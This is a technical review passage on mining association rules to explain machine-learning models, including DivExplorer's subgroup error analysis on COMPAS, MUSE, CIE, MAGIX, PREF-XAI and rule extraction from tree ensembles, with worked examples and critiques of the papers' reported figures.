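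The rule works better for sorting graphs before solving them. If a user sent every graph that meets its conditions to an exact solver, they would send 15% of the graphs and catch 88% of the hard ones. However, the rule's confidence on new graphs from the same sources would be at most 0.20 and could well be lower, because Sharman and Hassini had already dropped the graphs that every solver handled, and any of those that meet the conditions would lower it.

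### A graph neural network's preferences

The second paper's method, ARM-Explainer, does mine the model's own output. The model is a graph neural network called HGS, which scores each node by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. A simple procedure then builds the clique, starting from the highest-scoring node and working down the list, adding each node that connects to all the nodes already chosen. The network trains without known solutions, on an objective that rewards high scores for connected pairs of nodes and penalises high scores for unconnected pairs.

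Sharman and Hassini trained the network separately on graphs from Twitter and on BHOSLIB and DIMACS, two benchmark collections of much larger and denser graphs. They trained two versions on each. The Twitter versions used three and ten input features. The dense-graph versions used two and nine, because one feature had the same value for every node in those graphs. The miner then searched for node features associated with a score in the top or bottom fifth of a graph. It found 60 rules, and the eight with the highest lifts each have a single condition.

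| Test graphs | Input features | Condition on the node | Node's score | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dense | 2 | degree in lowest fifth | top fifth | 0.085 | 0.499 | 2.50 |
| dense | 2 | degree in highest fifth | bottom fifth | 0.085 | 0.496 | 2.48 |
| dense | 9 | spread of neighbours' degrees in highest fifth | top fifth | 0.085 | 0.491 | 2.45 |
| dense | 9 | spread of neighbours' degrees in lowest fifth | bottom fifth | 0.080 | 0.477 | 2.39 |
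| Twitter | 3 | degree in highest fifth | top fifth | 0.058 | 0.283 | 1.41 |
| Twitter | 3 | degree in lowest fifth | bottom fifth | 0.094 | 0.481 | 2.40 |
| Twitter | 10 | number of triangles in highest fifth | top fifth | 0.067 | 0.327 | 1.64 |
| Twitter | 10 | eigenvector centrality in lowest fifth | bottom fifth | 0.101 | 0.518 | 2.59 |

A node's degree is its number of connections, and its eigenvector centrality is higher when its neighbours are well connected. These rules are only tendencies, since even the best is right about half the time, against a base rate of 0.2. The first rule has a class support of 0.085/0.2, or about 0.43, so more than half of the top-scoring nodes in the dense graphs do not meet its condition.

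On Twitter, well-connected nodes are somewhat more likely to get a top score, as the training objective would suggest. Surprisingly, the rules for the dense graphs show that the two-feature network tends to give top scores to the nodes with the fewest connections. Sharman and Hassini take this reversal as a sign that their method picks up patterns specific to each dataset, but it could equally be a symptom of a fault in the network. On three dense graphs in which node degrees vary widely, the two-feature network found cliques of 13, 20 and 26 nodes, while the nine-feature network found cliques of 26, 46 and 58. A preference for poorly connected nodes might well produce such small cliques, but the paper doesn't test this.

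The paper's title refers to improving the network as well as explaining it, but the mined rules played no part in the improvement. Sharman and Hassini added the seven extra features before any mining, because they assumed that nodes in large cliques would have different values for them. On the 34 dense test graphs, the median size of the largest clique found rose from 29.5 to 36, or 22%, and the mean rose from 68.2 to 72.4, or 6%. The cliques grew on 28 graphs, stayed the same on five and shrank on one. On Twitter, the median stayed at 13 and the mean rose from 15.11 to 15.68. Sharman and Hassini trained each version of the network only once, so the figures don't show how much of the gain would remain in a second run.

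The rules suggest which of the new features mattered. On the dense graphs, the condition for a top score changed from low degree to a wide spread in the neighbours' degrees. These two features have a correlation of 0.04, so the second adds new information. On Twitter, the condition changed from high degree to a high number of triangles, but those features have a correlation of 0.98, so the second adds little. This fits Sharman and Hassini's view that extra features help when they add information, but the evidence is weak because it covers only two datasets and several features were added at once. Retraining the network with only the spread of neighbours' degrees added would test this directly.

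### Mining a classifier's errors

Pastor and colleagues asked a different question: for which groups of people does a classifier make unusually many mistakes? Their tool, DivExplorer, uses itemsets to describe the groups. For each frequent itemset it computes an error rate, such as the false-positive rate. This is the share of truly negative rows that the classifier wrongly assigns to the positive class. The divergence of an itemset I is then

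Δ(I) = f(I) − f(D),

where f is the chosen rate and D is the whole table. In the language of rules, a group's false-positive rate is the confidence of "these conditions hold and the true class is negative, so the model predicts positive". Unlike lift, divergence subtracts the overall rate instead of dividing by it.

In the loan table, suppose again that applicants 1 to 4 default and the rest repay, and count "refuse" as the positive class. The model refuses one of the six people who would have repaid, so the overall false-positive rate is 0.17. Among people with short jobs, applicants 5 and 9 would have repaid and the model refuses one of them, so the rate is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.33. Among people with low incomes, only applicant 5 would have repaid and the model refuses him, so the rate is 1.0 and the divergence is 0.83. Low income has a support of 0.5 in this table, but its false-positive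 rate comes from one person, because support counts everyone in the group while the false-positive rate uses only members who are actually negative.

The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that estimates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending within two years. The table has 6,172 defendants and records whether each one reoffended. Pastor and colleagues treated a "high risk" score as the positive prediction, so a false positive is someone who got a high-risk score and did not reoffend.

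| Group | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| all defendants | 0.088 |
| African-American men | 0.150 |
| African-American men with no prior offences | 0.097 |
| African-American men with more than three prior offences | 0.267 |
| the same, aged 25 to 45 | 0.308 |

Among groups with at least 10% support, the one in the last row has the highest false-positive divergence, 0.22. Its support is 13%, or about 800 men. The reported test statistic of 7.1 implies that roughly 220 of them did not reoffend, so the false-positive rate is based on a reasonable number of cases. False negatives were more common than average among white defendants over 45. COMPAS gave no high-risk score to 92.9% of those who went on to reoffend, compared with 69.8% of reoffenders overall.

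Computing the rates added less than 7% to the time needed to extract the itemsets. FP-Growth keeps three counts for each itemset: the false positives, the true negatives, and the rows to ignore because their true class is positive. At a minimum support of 1%, the whole search finished within 20 seconds on five of six datasets. On the sixth, a German credit table with 21 features, it took up to 150 seconds.

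### Why the search has to be complete

A group's error rate, like confidence, can rise or fall as conditions are added, so a program can't use it to rule out the smaller groups inside that group. Slice Finder, an earlier tool with a similar purpose, examines larger groups first and stops adding conditions to a group once the model does badly enough on it.

Pastor and colleagues compared the two tools on an artificial table of 50,000 rows with ten random yes-or-no features. They trained a classifier to predict "positive" whenever the first three, a, b and c, were equal. Then they switched the true class to negative for half of those rows, so that the false positives would all fall there. For a classifier that learned the pattern perfectly, the false-positive rate would be 1/7 both in the whole table and among rows with a = 0, so checking one feature at a time would not reveal the problem.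 The rate would rise to 1/3 when a and b are both 0, and to 1 when all three are 0.

DivExplorer ranked the two triples, all zeros and all ones, highest. Slice Finder reported the six pairs contained in them and stopped, because the pairs already met its threshold for poor performance. It found the triples only after that threshold was changed. In single-threaded runs, Slice Finder took 18 seconds and DivExplorer took 4.

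A complete search also lets the tool divide a group's divergence among its items using the Shapley value from game theory. An item's Shapley value is the average change in divergence when it is added, taken over every order in which the items could be added. In the loan table, the group with low income and a short job has a divergence of 0.83. If low income is added first, it contributes 0.83 and the short job contributes 0. If the short job is added first, it contributes 0.33 and low income contributes 0.50. The averages are 0.67 for low income and 0.17 for the short job, which sum to 0.83 apart from rounding. The search has already found all the smaller groups needed for this calculation, because every subset of a frequent itemset is frequent.

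For the COMPAS group with the rate of 0.308, having more than three prior offences contributed most to the divergence, followed by race, and being male contributed little. An item can also lower a divergence. African-American men have a false-positive divergence of 0.062, but it drops to 0.009 among those with no prior offences. When two items nearly always occur together, the Shapley value splits the credit between them, so each can look less important than it does alone.

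To test whether people could use DivExplorer's output, Pastor and colleagues planted a bias in a neural network by relabelling all defendants over 45 with a misdemeanour charge as reoffenders in its training data. Then 35 computer science students, in four groups, tried to name the people most affected by errors. Eight of the nine students who saw DivExplorer's output (88.89%) named the planted group or one of its two conditions, compared with 37.5% of those who saw explanations from LIME, which estimates the features that mattered for a single prediction, and 20% of those who saw only example cases. Most of the students who used Slice Finder named one condition but not both. The groups were small. The planted bias also had exactly the form that DivExplorer searches for, a combination of feature values, so the study is better evidence that people can read the output than that the tool would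 find other kinds of fault.

Wu reproduced the computational results after a series of discussions with the original team (*Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2021 Paper*).

### Smaller groups and later work

Minimum support strongly affects which group ranks as most divergent. Later in 2021, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, searched COMPAS again with a minimum support of 1.75%, or about 100 people. The most divergent group was now men under 25 with more than three prior offences, whose false-positive rate was 0.68. The reported divergence of 0.594 and test statistic of 6.1 fit only one pair of small counts, 15 false positives among 22 men who did not reoffend. The gap from the overall rate of 0.088 is still far too large to attribute to chance in a sample of 22. But 0.68 is a rough estimate, and this group was selected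 as the most divergent of a great many.

Lowering the threshold can never make the top divergence smaller, because the search still includes all the larger groups. The top divergence can be expected to grow, because a group's error rate is a weighted average of the rates in its parts, so some part is at least as far from the overall rate as the whole group is. Pastor and colleagues conclude from this that cutting a feature more finely never hides a divergence. When they split "more than three prior offences" into four to seven and more than seven, the second range had the larger divergence. For the same reason, any search for the most extreme group tends to favour the smallest groups that the threshold allows.

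The second 2021 paper also extended divergence from yes-or-no errors to any numerical outcome, including positions in a ranking. For a ranking, the analyst first assigns each position a value. If a university admits the top k applicants, for example, those positions get 1 and the rest get 0, and a group's divergence is its admission rate minus the overall rate. Pastor and colleagues applied the method to the first-year grades of 21,791 law students. Black men with low entrance-exam scores had the lowest grades relative to the average, and race contributed far more to the gap than the exam score did. Those grades are data, not a model's output, so the result describes the students and schools in the table.

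Later researchers extended the approach to other kinds of data. The DivExplorer project lists two papers from 2023, one on a hierarchical way to find anomalous subgroups and one on speech models. *Houston we have a Divergence* (2024) analyzes how well speech-recognition models perform on different subgroups. A complete search becomes too slow on tables with many features, so *Divisi* (2025) uses a fast approximate search. It runs in an interactive notebook where analysts can re-rank groups, refine them and see how they overlap. In a study with 13 practitioners, the tool helped uncover surprising patterns and encouraged more thorough exploration.

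*Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (2026) examines the support threshold itself. Its method grows a tree and searches the leaves, and combinations of leaves, for the group whose outcomes differ most from those of the whole table. The difference is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares whole distributions instead of error rates. In a test without a support threshold, the method found the most deviating group on 10 of 19 datasets and had the best average rank of the methods compared, 1.789. The test still excluded groups of fewer than 50 training rows because their estimates were too variable to use. The COMPAS rate of 0.68 is based on only 22 men, well below that minimum.

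## Which of the many mined rules should be kept?

The German credit table produced more than 69,000 rules before the miner reached its limit. That is too many to read, so an analyst who wants to explain a model has to choose a short list. The analyst can drop some rules without much argument, because a shorter rule describes the same rows at least as well. Researchers disagree about whether to favor the remaining rules that cover many rows or those that are nearly always right, and about how much weight to give the reader's wishes.

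### Removing redundant rules

*On Optimal Rule Discovery* (Li, 2005) keeps a rule only if its confidence is higher than that of every shorter rule made from some of its conditions. In Li's example, a bank approves credit cards for 85% of applicants who earn more than $30,000, and for 84% of those who earn that much and also have a certain occupation. Li drops the longer rule because its confidence is lower. The same test works with lift and several other measures. Dropping the longer rule never leaves a row uncovered, because the shorter rule covers every row that the longer one does.

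In the loan table, Li's test keeps four of the seven rules for refusal, those with the conditions low income, rent, short job, and rent with a short job. The three it removes add conditions to low income, which already predicts refusal with a confidence of 1.0. Closed itemsets also left four rules, but the two lists share only "low income, so refuse". They differ because closed itemsets give the longest description of each group of rows, while Li's test tends to keep the shortest.

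The test also speeds up the search. A rule's counterexamples are the rows that meet its conditions but receive another class. If adding a condition removes none of them, it can only remove rows that the rule got right. The same is true in any smaller group of those rows, so the program can skip the longer rule and all its extensions. A rule with a confidence of 1.0 has no counterexamples, so the program doesn't extend it.

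However, the test can remove exceptions that anyone relying on the shorter rule would want to know about. If the bank approved only 30% of the high earners with that occupation, the longer approval rule would also fail the test. Li suggests looking for exceptions after choosing the strong rules. With two classes, mining rules for both also solves the problem. In this example, the rule "over $30,000 and this occupation, so refuse" passes the test because its confidence is 70%, against 15% for high earners in general.

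Li points out that the highest-scoring rules may all describe the same part of the table, so keeping only those rules could leave the remaining rows without any rule.

### Should rules be common or reliable?

Bayardo required a reasonably high support because classification rules should also apply to data outside the table they were mined from. Wang, He and colleagues, in *Mining Confident Rules Without Support Requirement*, argued that rules with high support are often obvious, while rules with low support and high confidence usually bring new insights. In their experience, very few datasets have a clean structure that a few common rules can capture. Documents on one topic, for example, may have many alternative characteristics, each found in only a few of the documents. *Efficient Mining of High Confidence Association Rules without Support Thresholds* (1999) notes, for example, that a minimum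 support would hide an unusual combination of factors that has always caused some disease.

A classifier may treat a small group of rows differently from the rest, and a high minimum support discards the rules that describe that group. But a rule that covers three rows may hold only by chance.

Dropping the minimum support creates a practical problem, because the usual pruning relies on a property of support that confidence lacks. Wang and colleagues found a weaker property that confidence does have, which is that a confident rule has at least one equally or more confident extension for every feature it doesn't yet use. For example, if the data records everyone as male or female and 80% of people under 30 buy a product, then at least 80% of the men or at least 80% of the women under 30 must buy it, since the overall rate is a weighted average of the two.

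The search can use this property only by starting with the longest rules and removing conditions. In the loan table, adding job length to the rule "own home, so refuse" gives one rule for "own home and short job", with a confidence of 0.5, and another for "own home and long job", with a confidence of 0. Neither reaches a minimum confidence of 0.7, so the program can discard the shorter rule without counting it.

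Starting from the longest rules takes a lot of space, because a complete row that occurs only once in the table is itself a rule with a confidence of 1.0. Wang and colleagues often found that the rules and candidates took up many times more space than the table, so they designed their algorithm to work from disk. *Mining interesting rules without support requirement* extends the property to other rule measures.

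### Decision sets built from frequent itemsets

A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), a method that builds decision sets from frequent itemsets. Apriori first finds all combinations of conditions that hold for at least 1% of rows. MUSE then assembles them into two-level rules. The outer condition picks out a group, such as "housing = rent", and the inner rules describe the model's answers within that group, such as "if income is low, refuse".

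To choose among the possible rules, MUSE maximises a weighted sum of five rewards:

- few conditions in total
- few features that appear in both an outer condition and its inner rules
- few rows that satisfy more than one rule
- many rows that satisfy at least one rule
- few rows that a rule assigns to a different class from the model's

The user also sets limits, which in the experiments were 20 rules, five outer groups and seven conditions at either level. Rows that no rule covers get a default class. If two rules conflict on a row, it gets the class from the rule that agrees with the model more often.

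Finding the best set exactly is computationally infeasible, so MUSE uses a local search. It starts with the best single rule, then removes or swaps rules as long as the total improves by more than a tiny factor. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that the result scores at least about one fifth of the best possible total, but this guarantee is weak because even a set with no rules can score highly. To keep each reward positive, MUSE subtracts the number of conditions, overlaps or errors from a very large upper bound, so an empty set gets the full reward for all three. With equal weights and only ten candidate conditions at each level, it would score more than 99% of the maximum. The evidence that MUSE works must therefore come from experiments.

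Lakkaraju and colleagues used MUSE to explain a five-layer neural network that predicts depression from the records of about 33,000 people. MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20 to do the same. It had no clear advantage in the number of rules, because an earlier method, Interpretable Decision Sets, did equally well.

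In a user study, 33 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation and answered five questions, such as whether a woman of 65 would certainly be labelled healthy. Those who saw MUSE's rules answered 94.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 89.2% for Interpretable Decision Sets and 83.7% for an ordered list of rules. With about 11 people per group, the gap between the top two is only about three answers. The difference in time is larger, with averages of 160 seconds for MUSE, 231 for Interpretable Decision Sets and 368 for the ordered list.

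MUSE also lets users name features of interest, which then define the outer groups. Eleven further participants saw rules organised around the features in each question. They answered 98.3% of the questions correctly and took 78 seconds on average.

### How CIE selects by confidence

Moradi and Samwald object that frequent values often say little about a model's decisions, while a value that matters in one small region may be too rare to become a candidate. Their method, Confident Itemsets Explanation (CIE), has no minimum support. It works as follows:

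1. Run the classifier on the table and group the rows by predicted class.
2. Cut each numerical feature into ranges chosen by the user, such as 31 to 45 working hours a week.
3. For each class, compute the confidence of every item that occurs in the class's rows, and keep those that reach a minimum.
4. Join pairs of kept itemsets that differ in one item. Keep the larger itemset if it reaches the minimum and all its subsets do too.
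5. Repeat step 4 until no new itemset qualifies or the itemsets reach a maximum size.

CIE explains a single row by summing confidences for each class, as in the earlier example of the married salesperson, and predicts the class with the highest total. For a never-married technical support worker in the Adult income data, five itemsets point to the lower income class. Their confidences are 0.953, 0.897, 0.794, 0.783 and 0.776, which total 4.203.

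CIE chooses a subset of its itemsets to describe a whole class, using the same local search as MUSE. The objective is a weighted sum that rewards fidelity, coverage, few itemsets, few items in total, a small maximum itemset length, and few pairs of itemsets that share an item. Moradi and Samwald set the weights by cross-validation, and the user limits the number and length of itemsets. They write that the search guarantees an optimal solution, but Lakkaraju and colleagues proved only the one-fifth bound.

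The weights matter a lot because the rewards have different scales: fidelity is a share between 0 and 1, while coverage is a number of rows. With equal weights, covering one more row would count as much as raising fidelity from 0 to 1. Fidelity also counts only the rows that the model assigns to the class in question. In the loan table, "rent, so refuse" and "short job, so refuse" together match all five refused applicants, so they would get a fidelity of 1 for refusal. They also match applicants 6 and 9, whom the model approves, and MUSE would penalise both errors.

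The two methods also measure overlap differently. MUSE counts rows that satisfy two rules, while CIE counts pairs of itemsets with an item in common. "Low income" and "rent" share no item, so CIE counts no overlap, although both describe applicants 1 to 4. Moradi and Samwald argue that overlapping rules are useful because conflicts between them can reveal where the model's decisions are uncertain. But a conflict may also come from rules that are too coarse, since the model gives each row only one class.

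### What the confidence threshold misses and lets through

Step 4 prunes as if adding an item to a rule could never raise its confidence, which is true of support but not of confidence. Suppose a model judges 40 loan applicants, ten for each combination of low or high income with renting or owning. It refuses the ten renters with low incomes and the ten owners with high incomes, and approves everyone else. The model refuses 10 of the 20 applicants with low incomes and 10 of the 20 renters, so each item alone has a confidence of 0.5 for refusal. Together they have a confidence of 1.0. With a minimum of 0.7, CIE discards both items in step 3 and never tests the pair. An ordinary search by support would find the pair easily, since the pair and its class cover a quarter of the table.

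CIE saves work by requiring confident subsets, but it can therefore miss cases where features matter only in combination. Those cases are among the main reasons for mining itemsets instead of single items. The downward search of Wang and colleagues would keep the pair.

The threshold of 0.7 also lets in items that carry no information. In Moradi and Samwald's Adult example, the class "at most $50,000" is much larger than the other, but they don't state its base rate. It can be worked out from the item "capital gain at most 0", although their two figures disagree about this item. In one figure its confidence is 0.958 and its class support is 0.794, while in the other its confidence is 0.794. "Capital loss at most 0" has the same mismatch, with a confidence of 0.970 and a class support of 0.774 in the first figure and a confidence of 0.774 in the second. Three other items have matching confidences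 in both figures, so the first figure almost certainly has the two columns swapped for these two items.

Let b be the base rate of the lower income class. With a class support of 0.958 and a confidence of 0.794, people without capital gains make up 0.958b/0.794, or 1.207b, of the table. The network puts 37.5% of people with gains above $1,000 in the lower class, because their confidence for the higher class is 0.625. If we ignore the small gains in between, the people with gains must account for the remaining 4.2% of the lower class:

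0.375 × (1 − 1.207b) = 0.042b, so b ≈ 0.76.

The minimum confidence of 0.7 is below the base rate of the lower income class, so an item unrelated to the network's answer would pass. For example, working 31 to 45 hours a week has a confidence of 0.776 but a lift of 1.02, and working for a private employer has a lift of 1.03. For the higher income class, whose base rate is about 0.24, a rule needs a lift of 2.9 to reach the same threshold.

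This imbalance affects the explanations of single rows. For the married salesperson, the lower class won with a total of 3.099, but its four itemsets have lifts between 0.99 and 1.08, and four itemsets at exactly the base rate would add up to 3.03. The two itemsets for the higher class have lifts of 2.6 and 2.2. CIE reproduced the network's answer, but nothing in its list explains why the network gave that answer.

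A simple remedy, described in Li's paper, is to treat the base rate as a rule with no conditions and drop every rule that doesn't beat it. Using lift itself as the threshold, as Moradi and Samwald's printed formula implies, would also work. The capital-gain item would then score only 1.05.

### CIE's results

Moradi and Samwald compared how often each method's prediction for a single row agreed with the model's. The results for the neural network on the three tabular datasets were as follows.

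| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Thyroid disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIE | 0.917 | 0.904 | 0.882 |
| MUSE | 0.882 | 0.865 | 0.829 |
| LIME | 0.840 | 0.822 | 0.896 |
| Most important features per class | 0.767 | 0.759 | 0.740 |

CIE was ahead on Adult and COMPAS, while LIME was ahead on the thyroid data. Moradi and Samwald suggest that LIME does better there because many of the features are continuous. On Adult, always answering "at most $50,000" would agree with the network about 76% of the time, so the method in the last row is hardly better than this constant answer. Compared with the constant answer, CIE removes about two thirds of the disagreements with the network, and MUSE removes about half.

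CIE's advantage over MUSE shrinks when each class gets one short description. On Adult, CIE's average fidelity across a neural network, a support vector machine and boosted trees falls from 0.904 to 0.851, while MUSE's falls from 0.874 to 0.842.

These scores appear to come from the same rows that CIE mined. Moradi and Samwald trained the classifiers on one part of each table and explained predictions on the other, but they describe no further split between mining the rules and scoring them, and their fidelity formula sums over the dataset that supplies the itemsets. Scoring on the mined rows probably favours CIE, because an itemset found in a single row has a confidence of 1.0 and always votes for that row's class. Requiring confident subsets limits the effect, but only a test on new rows could show how much of CIE's lead is real.

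In the user study, 20 researchers and postgraduate students in AI and related fields rated explanations of 18 predictions on a scale of 1 to 5. They judged how easy each explanation was to understand, how well they could infer the model's behaviour from it, its size and its relevance. CIE averaged 3.41, LIME 2.83 and MUSE 1.74. On tabular data alone, the averages were 3.49, 2.91 and 2.24. The study did not test whether participants could predict the model's answers.

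In Lakkaraju and colleagues' survey, all 12 participants preferred MUSE to LIME, the opposite of Moradi and Samwald's result. Much of the difference is explained by the tasks. Lakkaraju and colleagues' participants wanted to answer questions about groups of patients, which MUSE's rules are designed for, while Moradi and Samwald's looked at single predictions, which LIME is designed for.

### Choosing rules on held-out rows

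Verma and Gupta (2021), in *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations*, tested several ways of choosing rules on rows that the miner had not used. Their own method, MAGIX, scores a rule by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a row meets the rule's conditions reduces our uncertainty about the model's answer. Divide the rows into four cells according to whether they meet the conditions and whether they receive the rule's class. With n for the count in a cell, r and c for its row and column totals, and N for all rows,

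mutual information = (1/N) × Σ n × log₂(nN / (r × c)).

MAGIX gives a rule's score a minus sign if the rule's lift is below 1. In the paper's example, the model assigns 1,600 of 2,000 rows to class 0. All three rules below predict class 0.

| Rows covered | Of these, class 0 | Confidence | Lift | F1 | MAGIX score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.545 | 0.118 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.615 | 0 |
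| 1,400 | 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.667 | −0.118 |

F1, which here combines confidence with class support, ranks the three rules in exactly the wrong order. The rule in the last row would also pass CIE's threshold of 0.7. Mutual information accounts for both reliability and size. In the loan table, confidence and lift can't distinguish "low income, so refuse" from "rent and short job, so refuse", but mutual information is 1.0 bits for the first rule and 0.40 bits for the second.

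The choice of score mattered less in practice than the example suggests. With 20 rules, mutual information beat F1 on seven of ten datasets, but the gap exceeded three percentage points on only one, where it was 25 points.

Verma and Gupta mined rules from 60% of each table, selected rules on another 20%, and scored them on the last 20%. For every method, they built the final list by repeatedly adding the rule that most improved agreement with the model on the selection data. Plain Apriori rules selected this way beat MUSE rules on nine of ten datasets. On a Wi-Fi dataset, 20 Apriori rules matched the model's predictions for 93.5% of the held-out rows, compared with 66.8% for 20 MUSE rules. MAGIX, which takes its conditions from explanations of single predictions, beat Apriori on nine datasets, though by less than two points on three of them.

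The comparison is somewhat unfair to MUSE, because Verma and Gupta counted every uncovered row as an error, whereas MUSE normally gives such rows a default class. They were also comparing MUSE with their own method. Still, choosing rules directly by their agreement with the model on held-out rows seems a strong baseline, and it has no weights to tune.

### Choosing rules by the reader's preferences

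All these methods look for one good list, but different users may want different rules. *PREF-XAI* (Greco, Karolczak and colleagues, 2026) chooses rules by the user's preferences. It mines rules from a neural network's predictions with Apriori, using equal-frequency ranges for numerical features, and keeps only rules with a confidence of 1.0. For a new row, it collects the rules that match both the row and the network's prediction, and the user ranks a few of them from most to least interesting. It then infers the user's preferences from this ranking and uses them to rank all the matching rules.

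Each rule gets the following score:

score = the sum of the weights of the features in the rule + w₁ × support + w₂ × confirmation − w₃ × (number of conditions / number of features).

Confirmation is the share of the class's rows that meet the rule's conditions, minus the share of all other rows that do. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Many sets of weights usually reproduce the user's ranking. One version of the method picks the weights that separate neighbouring rules in the ranking by the widest margin. Another draws 10,000 sets of weights that fit the ranking and averages them.

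User preferences can select a true but less complete rule, as applicant 1 in the loan table shows. Suppose a user puts a weight of 0.4 on housing, 0.3 on job length and 0.3 on keeping rules short. Five rules with a confidence of 1.0 match this applicant. "Rent and short job, so refuse" scores highest, at 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.5. "Low income, so refuse" scores lowest, at −0.1, although it is the only one of the five that describes all five refusals.

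Greco and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on data about bank customers, telecom customers and home-equity loans. Each simulated user had random weights in the same scoring formula and ranked a random sample of rules. Both versions usually recovered most of the user's true top five rules, and the averaged weights did slightly better overall. Results improved as the user ranked more rules, up to about 12 to 14, and Greco and colleagues recommend asking for 7 to 12. Because the simulated users follow the formula that the method fits, the tests show that the method can recover such preferences from short rankings, but not that real people have preferences of this form.

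In a worked example on breast cancer data, a simulated user ranked 10 rules. The method's top five rules matched the top five under the user's true weights, including two that the user had not ranked. The printed correlation between the two full rankings, 0.41, is too low. The rankings order only 3 of the 105 pairs of rules differently, which gives a correlation of 0.94.

The recovered weights are less reliable than the rankings. The simulated user in this example gave support a weight of 0.114 and confirmation 0.003, but the method recovered 0 and 0.180. Greco and colleagues attribute this to the strong correlation between the two measures, but the measures are equivalent here. A rule with a confidence of 1.0 has no counterexamples, so its confirmation equals its class support, which is support divided by the class's base rate. A ranking therefore can't show which of the two a user cares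 about.

Greco and colleagues also count how many new rules the method ranks above the user's favourite from the sample. This count averaged 1.3 to 1.7 for the bank, 4.6 to 5.4 for the telecom company and 3.0 to 3.5 for the loans. They take a higher count to mean that the method is better at discovering rules, but the count depends heavily on how many rules match a row. If a user ranks 10 random rules out of 50, on average the user would prefer 3.6 of the other 40 to their favourite of the 10, so a method that recovered the preferences perfectly would average 3.6.

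They also write that a minimum confidence of 1.0 guarantees perfect fidelity, but this holds only for the rows used in mining. On a new row, some matching rules may predict a different class from the network's. The method removes these rules before the user sees the list, so the user can't tell how often the mined rules disagree with the network on new rows.

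## Can rules be mined from the reasons behind each prediction?

All the rules so far came from transactions that listed every feature of an applicant, whether or not the model used it. The miner therefore also picked up features that happened to occur with a prediction, such as the currency when everyone borrowed in euros. Some methods try to avoid this by including in each transaction only the predicted class and the features that mattered for that prediction. The miner then searches for reasons that many predictions share.

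Suppose the loan model refuses applicants with low incomes and approves everyone else. A perfect record of its reasons would contain {low, refuse} five times and {high, approve} five times. Mining this record with a minimum count of 3 gives two rules, while mining the whole rows gives 14. The rule "rent and short job, so refuse", which had a confidence of 1.0, disappears because the model doesn't use housing or job length.

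Analysts rarely have a perfect record of the reasons behind each prediction. If the model is an ensemble of decision trees, they can read the conditions off the trees. For other models, they need a local explainer, which estimates what mattered for one prediction, and any mistakes it makes end up in the table used to mine the rules.

### Paths through decision trees

A decision tree sends each row from the root to a leaf through a series of tests, such as "is income low?", and the leaf gives the class. A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the data and combines their votes. Deng (2014), in *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees*, treated each path from a root to a leaf as a transaction whose items are the conditions on the path and the class at the leaf, so support counts paths instead of rows.

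In Deng's example, a coach picks 10 of 20 players, and the team wins if exactly one of players 1 and 2 is picked. Deng simulated 100 matches and trained a forest of 100 trees. Player 1's presence alone barely predicts the result, since the team won 24 of the 46 matches with player 1 and 32 of the 54 without. But the four most frequent pairs of conditions in the trees were the four combinations of players 1 and 2 being in or out. Each occurred in about 4% of the paths and had a confidence of 1.0. The next pair, player 12 out and player 5 in, occurred in 3.4% of the paths and had a confidence of 0.70 for a win, although neither player affects the result. Confidence therefore separates the real pairs from the spurious one much more clearly than frequency does.

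The example shows that tree paths preserve the pattern, but mining the 100 matches directly would also have found the four combinations, because each covers at least 22 matches and has a confidence of 1.0.

Many paths include an unnecessary condition, so Deng removes a condition if the rule's error rises by less than 5% without it. "Players 1, 2 and 19 out, so lose" covers 7 of the 100 matches. Without player 19 it covers 22 and still makes no errors. Deng then builds an ordered list of rules, which had a significantly lower error rate than a single decision tree on 13 of 20 datasets and a higher one on five. These errors are measured against the true classes, and the rules take their classes from the training data instead of the forest, so the result is weak evidence of how well they describe the forest.

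Boström, Gurung and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Random Forest Predictions with Association Rules*, wanted rules that explain the forest's own predictions. They noted that using one transaction per leaf gives a leaf with one training row as much weight as a leaf with a hundred, so they compared this approach with three alternatives on eight datasets, using forests of 100 trees. The table gives averages over all their support and confidence settings.

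| What one transaction stands for | Transactions | Items in each | Predictions that no rule fits | Predictions that some rule contradicts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a leaf | 5,560 | 3.5 | 27% | 11% | 84 |
| a row's path through one tree | 28,413 | 3.1 | 22% | 18% | 221 |
| a row, with its paths through all trees merged | 284 | 8.5 | 34% | 7% | 5 |
| a row, with only the paths of trees that agree with the forest | 284 | 8.4 | 34% | 5% | 5 |

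None of the four was best on every dataset. They also needed different minimum supports, so the percentages partly reflect those settings. The clearest difference is in speed, where merging the paths was at least 17 times as fast.

However, merging also gives the miner almost the same input as before, which was whole rows labeled with the forest's predictions. The eight datasets have 7.6 features on average, so a complete row with its class would have 8.6 items. The merged transactions have about 8.5, because with 100 trees nearly every feature appears on some path.

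The rules can be very clear. On tic-tac-toe endgames, Boström and colleagues mined a forest with more than 9,000 leaves and found all eight winning lines for x, each as a single rule. Some rules gave the right answer where the forest gave the wrong one, and a test of fidelity would count those cases against the rules.

Later work uses the paths as candidate rules and focuses on choosing among them. In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, Takemura and Inoue (2024) let users write requirements as a logic program, such as "at most ten conditions" or "at least 2% of the rows", and a solver finds the best set of rules that meets them. On the Adult income data, their sets averaged 1.4 rules and agreed with a boosted tree ensemble on 86% of held-out rows. Always answering "at most $50,000" would agree on about 79%, judging by the precision and recall they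 report. RuleFit, an older method that combines rules in a linear model, agreed with a random forest on 94% of rows but needed 358 rules and other terms. Takemura and Inoue selected rules by their accuracy on the true classes, and they note that selecting for fidelity might improve it. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) control the number of rules and the length of each rule together. This improved accuracy, and their method outperformed earlier ones for extracting rules.

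### CEGA: mining the output of local explainers

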